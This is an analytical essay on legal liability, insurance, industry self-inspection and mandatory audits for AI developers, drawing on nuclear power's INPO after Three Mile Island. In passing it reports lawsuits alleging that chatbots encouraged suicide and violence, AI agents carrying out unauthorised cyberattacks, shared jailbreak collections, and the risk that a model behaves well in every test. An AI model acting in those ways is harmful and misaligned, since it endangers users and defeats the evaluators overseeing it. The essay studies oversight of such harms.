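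Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, would instead ask whether the work requires judgement because the science is uncertain and experts reasonably disagree, whether bad outcomes happen even when practitioners are competent, and whether society needs the work done anyway. Doctors meet all three conditions. Some of their patients will die whatever they do, and a jury that sees only the death may find fault too easily. Electricians fail the first condition because they largely agree on how to wire a house safely. Barbers fail the second because competent barbers can avoid bad outcomes, and keepers of tigers fail the third because society doesn't need people to keep tigers.

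Choi thinks software developers meet all three conditions. Any complex program contains undetected errors, and once somebody finds one, an outsider can easily call the programmer careless. The first condition resembles Wilensky's idea that professions rest on knowledge that nobody can reduce to a program. But Wilensky was explaining why the public accepts an occupation's authority, whereas Choi is explaining when a jury should defer to it.

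Professional status would also expose developers to some claims they can now avoid. As Choi (2024) points out in *AI Malpractice*, malpractice is an exception to the economic loss rule, and a client can't sign away the right to sue for it. The hospital with the faulty billing program would therefore have a claim. Codes of ethics would also matter more. Under ordinary negligence, a jury can find a developer careless even if the developer followed the ACM's code. If the law judged developers by their profession's customs, a code that shaped those customs would help to set the legal standard. Choi concludes that the usual plan, in which a field improves its ethics to win recognition, has the order backwards.

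The main objection is that customary care lets a profession excuse its bad habits. Under that standard, the owner of the *T. J. Hooper* would probably have won, because almost nobody in the trade supplied radios. Choi acknowledges that members of a profession may protect each other in a "conspiracy of silence". He replies that courts need the standard only where they have no objective way to judge the work, and that some accountability is better than none. The danger seems greater in AI than in medicine. Hundreds of thousands of doctors work for thousands of employers, so a patient's lawyer can usually find one to testify. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and most of the people who know how those companies operate work for them.

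Choi notes that courts have started to second-guess the expert opinions of architects and engineers, and some scholars see the same trend in medicine. A state licence therefore doesn't guarantee an engineer more lenient treatment.

### Whether AI developers would qualify

Choi doubts that the argument for software developers carries over to people who build AI models. Model builders may exercise less judgement than it seems, because they reuse standard software, adjust a limited number of settings and can measure a model's errors more easily than programmers can measure errors in their code. AI was also not yet essential, so society would lose little if the threat of lawsuits held some of it back.

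Choi compares AI with early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute, which summarises the common law for judges, classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because pilots could not be certain of controlling their aircraft, a crash could do serious harm, and flying was neither common nor essential. People who carry on ultrahazardous activities are strictly liable for the harm they cause. Choi recommends strict liability for AI in the short term. Later, courts could use ordinary negligence for work on which experts agree and the malpractice standard for work on which they don't. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also prefers strict liability in the near term.

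The claim about judgement fits the routine training of a model better than the decision to release one. The dispute between METR and Anthropic over a threshold is the kind of reasonable disagreement that Choi's first condition describes. The claim that AI is inessential was also easier to defend in 2024 than now. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma draws the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity and proposes licensing AI engineers to help the field mature.

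One clear advantage of strict liability over negligence here is that a jury would not have to estimate how much a precaution would have reduced the risk. The developer would pay for the harm either way, so it would have to make that estimate itself, in advance, with better information than any jury could get. But the threat of liability is limited to what the developer can pay.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

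The first large group of cases concerns mental health. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated lawsuits in which users or their families blame OpenAI's ChatGPT for delusions and suicides. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports 12. The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight cases, five of which concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old.

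These families mostly use established product law. The parents of one teenager, Adam Raine, claim strict liability and negligence for a defective design and a failure to warn, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. The plaintiffs in four of the eight cases also plead *negligence per se*, which lets them prove that the defendant broke a safety law rather than that it failed to take reasonable care.

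More suits followed in October 2026, when eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI within two days. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe what they allege. Together with other recent cases, they show how many different duties plaintiffs think a developer has:

| Plaintiffs | Harm alleged | What they say the developer should have done |
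|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's parents | Their son's suicide | Designed the product safely and warned of its dangers |
| A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University | The chatbot encouraged the gunman | Given a warning that could have prevented it |
| Parents of a woman with epilepsy | Death after ChatGPT planned how she would come off her medication | Not practised medicine without a licence |
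| Eight states | Physical and financial harm, and misuse of children's data | Told the truth about safety and obtained proper consent |
| Four advocacy groups, against five developers | Unauthorised cyberattacks by AI agents, and the risk of catastrophe | Stopped an unfair business practice |

The main issue in the Florida case is duty. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a serious defence because courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. It would be weaker if the plaintiff could prove that the company had seen the conversations and recognised the danger.

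In the epilepsy case, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents are trying to apply a licensing law to a machine. New York's highest court considered a similar claim in 1926, from a patient who became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. It held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, and that the patient had to show that the treatment itself was careless. The state's legislature later changed that rule. If a California court takes the earlier New York view, the parents will still have to prove that no careful doctor would have given the medication plan.

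Plaintiffs who rely on product law also have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. A company would rather call it a service, or call its answers speech, which the US Constitution protects. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its answers. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a George Mason University slide presentation, explains that the label matters because products are subject to a large body of law that some people consider highly punitive.

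### Safety frameworks as evidence

A developer that follows its published safety framework might hope to use that as evidence of due care. So far, plaintiffs have made more use of companies' statements than the companies have. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety, and cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also quote its admissions about an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The advocacy groups that Platkin LLP represents base much of their case on the companies' own warnings about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control.

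Such warnings help plaintiffs because a defendant is usually responsible only for harm that a careful person could have foreseen. A company that has published a list of catastrophic risks can't easily claim that one of them came as a surprise. A general warning is weaker evidence that the company could have foreseen harm to a particular victim, though, as the Florida case illustrates.

Companies have probably had few chances to use their frameworks in their own defence, because cases at an early stage tend to be about whether the defendant had a duty at all. The tug case suggests that a framework will help only a little when they do get the chance. A jury could decide that the company set its thresholds too high, or that a rival's stricter rule was the reasonable one. A company that broke its own rules would be in a worse position, because its own staff would have identified the precaution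 it failed to take. Negligence law therefore gives lawyers the same reason to prefer vague frameworks as SB 53 does.

SB 53 will not help most of the families. In California, plaintiffs can rely on negligence per se only if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered and to protect people like them. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, so a violation has little to do with a single suicide. The law also sets no general duty of care. An earlier Californian bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. In a 2024 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, Choi welcomed that bill as a step towards judging the people who build AI systems. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

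### Europe's new product rules

American judges are deciding case by case whether software is a product, but the European Union has decided by statute that it is. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

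Several of its rules address the problems in the American cases. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A developer stays liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

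Under the directive, courts also presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act could therefore directly help a victim's claim. However, a product that meets every requirement can still be defective.

A company can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence could be very useful to AI developers, because nobody can test reliably for some dangerous behaviour. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove negligence in AI cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

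### What insurers will cover

Insurers can turn a vague threat of liability into specific safety rules, as Hartford did when it inspected the boilers it insured. They can do this for AI only if they are willing to insure it, and some have moved toward excluding it instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage from generative AI, for use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader clause that excludes any use of AI from several kinds of liability policy.

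Others sell specialised cover, mostly to businesses that use AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Its specialists test how often a system makes mistakes, and the policy pays if the system does worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses the customer's model before selling a similar policy, which it has offered through Lloyd's of London since 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Companies that pass its independent audit and adversarial tests can buy insurance, which is the closest AI has come to Hartford's method.

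These policies suit frequent, modest errors, such as a customer-service bot promising a discount the company never offered, because an insurer can count them and set a price. The largest developers also face the risk of much larger losses. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that its insurance may not cover a catastrophic incident. According to Zeballos-Roig's (2026) summary of the October version, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, no single insurer may have the capacity to cover one. Platkin LLP, citing an amended version from November, writes that the whole industry combined may not. The second summary comes from the company's opponents in court, but even the first means that a catastrophe could leave many victims unpaid.

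Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

AI losses are hard to insure because they could be large and because many could occur together. Hartford could insure thousands of boilers because they did not all explode on the same day, so premiums from the sound ones paid for the few that burst. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a single fault could cause claims from every customer at once. Hartford also had reason to inspect boilers strictly because it had to pay when they burst, and an insurer has no such reason to inspect a frontier model for a catastrophe it has not agreed to cover.

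## How an industry inspects itself: nuclear power after 1979

American nuclear utilities began to inspect one another after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because each expected to suffer for mistakes at other utilities' plants. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they fund and that has no legal power over them. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, considers INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the NRC's.

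### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and has to stay under water. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had been sent the signal to close.

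Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The valve sat on top of the tank whose level the operators were watching, and water rushing towards the leak made the tank look full while the reactor emptied. They had been trained never to overfill that tank, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody died.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It found that the operators' mistakes had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident, and that poor training had left them unprepared. The operators all held federal licences, but at the time a candidate could fail the questions on emergency procedures and still get a licence if the average mark was high enough.

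Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut back the emergency water. No harm came of it because they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote memos urging the company to warn its customers, but it had not done so by the time of the 1979 accident.

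The Kemeny Commission wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, and to collect and study what went wrong at every plant. Utility executives had started planning something similar before the commission reported in October.

### Hostages of each other

The best-known account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews. The title describes the executives' position after the accident, when a utility could lose the use of a sound reactor because another company had trained its staff badly. In spring 1979 the NRC had the other operating reactors of the same make shut down for changes. It also stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. Three Mile Island's other reactor, which was undamaged, did not run again until October 1985.

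The threat of closure explains INPO's creation better than insurance does, though some writers give insurance more weight. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability, all reactor owners must contribute if the damage from any one accident exceeds private cover. Reddy, in a blog post on AI liability, argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post very hostile to the NRC, calls the act a suicide pact and treats it as the reason INPO exists. The timing doesn't fit well, because Congress added the shared payments in 1975, four years before the utilities did anything. The payments were also small, at up to $5 million per reactor per accident, and a few weeks' shutdown of a large reactor would probably have cost its owner more.

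### An INPO evaluation

For most of its history, INPO has evaluated each plant about every two years. A team of fifteen to twenty people studies the plant's record, then spends around two weeks on site. Some of them work for INPO and others are on loan from other utilities, so a maintenance supervisor from one plant may watch mechanics at another. The people on loan know the usual shortcuts because they have seen their own crews take them, and they bring good ideas back to their own plants.

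The team spends most of its time watching people work. It checks whether operators pass on everything the next shift needs to know, whether mechanics follow the written procedure, and how a crew handles an emergency on the simulator. Team members discuss their observations with the plant's managers as they go, so the managers can correct errors of fact. At the end, INPO presents the findings to the utility's chief executive and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

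The report is confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face peers who understand what the rating means and who could lose their own plants if his has an accident. The utilities also own a mutual company that insures their plants against damage, and it takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. According to Camacho, outside insurers also refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

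People who live near a plant can't find out its INPO rating, because the ratings are secret. A public-interest group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because they had been supplied voluntarily. The argument for secrecy is that plant staff speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. Boiler inspectors didn't need secrecy, because they could measure the thickness of a steel plate without relying on what staff told them.

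### Training and licences

The NRC and INPO share responsibility for the people in the control room. The NRC licenses each of them as either an operator, who works the controls, or a senior operator, who directs the operators. Candidates take a written examination and a practical test on the plant and its simulator. The licence lasts six years, covers only the plant the candidate trained on, and ends early if the holder leaves the job. Holders take a practical test every year and a written one every two. After Three Mile Island the NRC also raised the pass mark and stopped passing candidates who failed a section but had a good average.

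This is much narrower than an engineer's state licence. It is closer to a pilot's permission to fly one type of aircraft, and it covers operators but not designers.

INPO accredits the training courses for these operators and for maintenance workers and other technical staff. Its process resembles ABET's, and accreditation lasts four years. The NRC accepts INPO's accreditation as evidence that a training programme is adequate. Scott Morris, a former NRC official whom Camacho interviewed, describes this as delegating some of the regulator's authority.

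### Did the reactors get safer?

The usual measure is the number of *scrams*, or emergency reactor shutdowns. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic scrams in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Fewer scrams mean fewer equipment failures and operator mistakes. They also save money. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

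It is difficult to say how much of this INPO caused. A 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effect on the country's reactors and, Camacho reports, found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no reactors outside INPO for comparison. Meanwhile, the NRC placed inspectors permanently at each plant and required better simulators and control rooms. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits this tougher enforcement and the earlier protesters who taught themselves enough engineering to find faults in particular plants.

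Competition can't explain most of the fall in scrams, which came in the 1980s. Many states opened their electricity markets only from the late 1990s, giving owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. That leaves INPO and the NRC as possible causes, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate their effects.

The lack of a U.S. nuclear accident since 1979, which INPO's supporters also cite, is weaker evidence than it sounds because luck could explain it. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and have run for more than 4,500 since. If the risk never changed and there was only ever going to be one meltdown in those 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of it falling in the first 500 would be one in ten. Scrams are better evidence because they happened far more often.

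### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's best-known success is at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that belonged to the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had criticised its management for years, and the company had kept promising to improve. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered both reactors to shut down. In early 1988 INPO told the company that corporate management was at fault, and within months the chairman and the president had both left. The plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

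INPO and the NRC succeeded together. INPO could criticize a chief executive in ways a federal agency would have found hard, and the company's directors took the criticism seriously because it came from the industry. But INPO's confidential criticism had failed for years before the NRC closed the plant.

INPO's worst failure was at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977. In March 2002 workers repairing the lid of its reactor vessel found a hole the size of a football. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years. Rust had repeatedly clogged air filters in the building, and photographs from 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid.

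Neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had caught the corrosion in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. The owner, FirstEnergy, later paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case, and the reactor stayed shut for two years.

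INPO responded to the leak at Davis-Besse with its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which describes Three Mile Island as the industry's first significant wake-up call. Davis-Besse's good record may have been part of the problem. Inspectors who compare plants by how smoothly they run will tend to trust those that run without interruption, and a slow leak doesn't cause an emergency shutdown until the reactor lid gives way. AI evaluators face the same risk of misplaced trust with a model that behaves well in every test.

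### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The AI organization most like INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as thresholds, red-teaming and outside assessment. The Forum has helped distribute more than $10 million for research, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

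The Frontier Model Forum does one of the jobs that the utilities gave INPO, which is to share safety information among members. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and models' dangerous abilities. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. If one developer finds a technique that works on everybody's models, it now has a way to warn the others, as Babcock & Wilcox's engineer wanted to do in 1977.

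The Forum does not inspect or rate its members. Its new Jailbreak Rating Framework, open for comment until 21 December, scores jailbreaks by how much dangerous ability they unlock and how easily people can find and use them.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Six developers |
| Shares problems among members | Yes | Yes, in three categories |
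| Sends peers to inspect members | Yes | No |
| Rates members | Yes, from 1 to 5 | No |
| Accredits training | Yes | No |
| Influences insurance | Yes | No |

Some important companies are outside the Forum. According to an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, xAI is the only major frontier laboratory that has not joined. xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the White House Accord, as did Nvidia, which isn't a member of the Forum either. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the six companies that agreed to the Accord's deadlines. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI both belong to the Forum and agreed to the deadlines.

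### Whether AI developers could have an INPO

Four conditions helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspect the industry. An accident at one utility's plant could hurt all the utilities, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO with its regulatory authority, the plants were similar, and their owners did not compete for customers.

One AI developer's troubles affect the others only a little. When eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, its rivals could still sell their models and may have gained some of its customers. In 1979, by contrast, the NRC shut down reactors merely because they had the same manufacturer as the one at Three Mile Island. A large enough AI accident might lead governments to treat every developer alike, and the lawsuit against five companies at once is a small step in that direction. The accident would not have to kill anyone,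 since Three Mile Island did not. But AI developers would be acting on a prediction, whereas the utilities had already seen one company's failure harm the rest.

A law could create some of this shared interest. Under the current Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner would owe up to about $166 million after a severe accident at any plant, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Six AI developers would have to promise about $2.7 billion each to match that. This shared liability would give each developer a reason to ask what the others were doing, and the money would compensate victims whom a single company's insurance might not cover. Legislation would be needed because no developer has an obvious reason to volunteer to pay for a rival's accident.

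Of these conditions, AI most clearly lacks a regulator. The NRC could close Peach Bottom, but American vetting of frontier models is voluntary. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the vetting covers, and the tests used to make that decision may be classified. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the Accord sets no deadline for the new auditors to finish their work. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate anything. The European Commission comes closest to the NRC's position because it can impose fines.

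Even in nuclear power, the regulator may not stay strong. The NRC is following White House instructions to cut back its oversight, and Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. INPO's success is being used to justify weakening the NRC, which helped INPO succeed.

The reactors of 1979 were nearly all of two basic types, so a supervisor from one plant could judge another. Frontier models are at least as similar to one another, developers run many of the same tests on them, and an engineer from Google could probably tell quickly whether OpenAI's monitoring was any good. Staffing the inspections would be harder, because INPO can borrow staff from dozens of plants, while a Forum inspection team would consist of employees of five direct competitors.

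Competition makes that hard for AI developers to accept. In 1979 most utilities had a regional monopoly, and state commissions let them pass reasonable costs on to customers, so they lost nothing by sharing a better maintenance method with utilities in other states. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, and the Forum had to build its sharing system around competition law. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, an online proposal for regulating AI developers, cites competition as the reason Anthropic abandoned its strictest promise about new models.

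INPO survived the arrival of competitive electricity markets, so competition doesn't necessarily end an inspection system that already works. It seems to be a bigger obstacle to starting one. INPO is having trouble recruiting nuclear start-ups, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others told Camacho that they might join later, and an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for small reactors.

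### Self-regulation, with or without a government

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary bodies can do useful work on AI safety, because the companies have the expertise and the money. Other writers are more doubtful. A Lawfare article argues that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. It recommends copying FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's rules bind its members, and the government can approve or change them. Another Lawfare article suggests building government supervision around the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, but admits that any such supervisor would follow the party in power. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for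 self-regulators in AI but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

The oil industry has tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending an INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted one in addition to strong federal regulation. In the chapter *Safety is not proprietary* of its final report, the commission urged that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, because the Institute was the industry's main lobbyist. In 2011 the Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety itself. The Frontier Model Forum has a milder version of this problem, since it writes safety guidance for its members and also comments on governments' proposals.

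Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a stronger body than the Forum and plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA and first wanted federal oversight for it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Authority would therefore lack the government supervision that gives FINRA's rules their force. Nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke its rules, or to a developer that refused to join.

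## Who audits AI developers

Illinois has made audits of the largest AI developers compulsory before anyone has created a body to certify the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Capitol News Illinois quotes him complaining that Congress and the president were unwilling to pass anything similar.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53, so its audit requirement covers only the largest developers. From 1 January 2028, these developers must each hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the act's main section.

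The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. A firm without its own experts could probably qualify if it had hired the right consultants. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year.

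The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial accounting, where it refers to a body of rules on planning an audit, gathering enough evidence and staying independent. Nobody has written the equivalent for AI safety. The closest fit is probably the standards accountants use to check claims that aren't about money, such as whether a cloud company follows its own security procedures. These would help an auditor confirm that a developer has a monitor and that staff respond to its alerts, but they wouldn't specify how many planted attacks the monitor should catch.

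The developer has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and list the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they have.

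The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The signature resembles an engineer's seal but carries less risk for the signer. Missouri could revoke Jack Gillum's licence after the Hyatt Regency collapse, but an AI auditor has no licence to lose. The act fines only the developer, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report itself, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to see some of them. But the act doesn't guarantee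 that anyone except the developer and its auditor will see the full report.

### What the audit checks

The main section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of compliance with that section mostly compares the developer's conduct with its own rules.

Suppose a framework commits the company to testing every model on questions about nerve agents, and to adding filters before release if the model answers more than 40% of them correctly. An auditor would reach these conclusions:

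| What happened | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Model scored 45%, released without filters | Deviation |
| Model scored 45%, filters added | Complied |
| Model scored 38%, released without filters, but 38% was already dangerous | Complied |
| Company raised its limit to 60%, published its reasons, then released a model that scored 45% | Complied |

An outsider would worry most about the third and fourth cases, but the auditor has no duty to object to either. Because the act requires developers to describe how they use industry standards, an auditor could raise the weak limit as a matter of good practice, but there is no standard limit to compare it with.

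Even so, a compliance audit would catch some real failures. A company under pressure to release a model might skip a test, run it on an early version, or leave a monitor unattended for a month. Outsiders now have no reliable way to find out. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, complained in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that "the AI companies grade their own homework".

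OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the bill, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it and called the audit rules "all liability and no standards". The biggest developers had less reason to worry about the audit requirement, because they already publish frameworks under California law and work with outside evaluators.

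### Who could do the work

In May 2026 the Republican leader of the Illinois Senate, John Curran, told a committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added amendments on who may do an audit and what it should include. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a week later a representative of TechNet, another trade group, still objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. After the bill became law, a column reproduced from the Chicago Tribune, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), described it as an order for an audit from a profession that doesn't exist.

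Wisor named two groups of candidates, the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and Averi. This is a contest over jurisdiction of the kind Andrew Abbott described. The accountants know how to collect and document evidence and defend an opinion in court, and the law already uses their wording for auditing standards. The evaluators know how models behave and how tests go wrong, but they are much smaller than the Big Four and have little experience of routine auditing work.

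Accountants seem likely to win much of the Illinois work, because most of it is checking whether a company did what it wrote down. They could subcontract the technical questions to the evaluators. That would be reasonable as long as the person who signs, like Duncan and Gillum, who also had subcontractors, is expected to understand the technical part well enough to know when a subcontractor's answer matters.

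### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than Illinois and require a federal licence for some auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees and records no vote.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, would need a yearly compliance audit by a third party, which would not need a licence. The wording of this requirement is close to the Illinois act's. A "very large" developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO) licensed by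 the Commerce Department.

Unlike an engineer's licence, this one would belong to an organisation. An applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would grant the licence only after finding that the plan was adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technology made the methods obsolete, or if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice.

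IVOs would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. The bill counts safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could pass this test while leaving out precautions worth far more than they cost. For example, a model would pass if it will bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. If a $100 million precaution would halve the chance of disaster, it would cut the expected loss by $5 billion. Learned Hand's formula would make it careless to leave the precaution out, but the bill's definition would not require it. In practice nobody can supply these numbers, so much would depend on the benchmarks in each verifier's plan.

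Each verifier would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't see the report first and ask for changes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days and, after a written finding, for renewable 90-day periods. The summary also says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier audits, and gives the Illinois law as an example.

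Supporters see competition between verifiers as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the bill to attract former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would set goals and licensed private regulators would compete over how to meet them.

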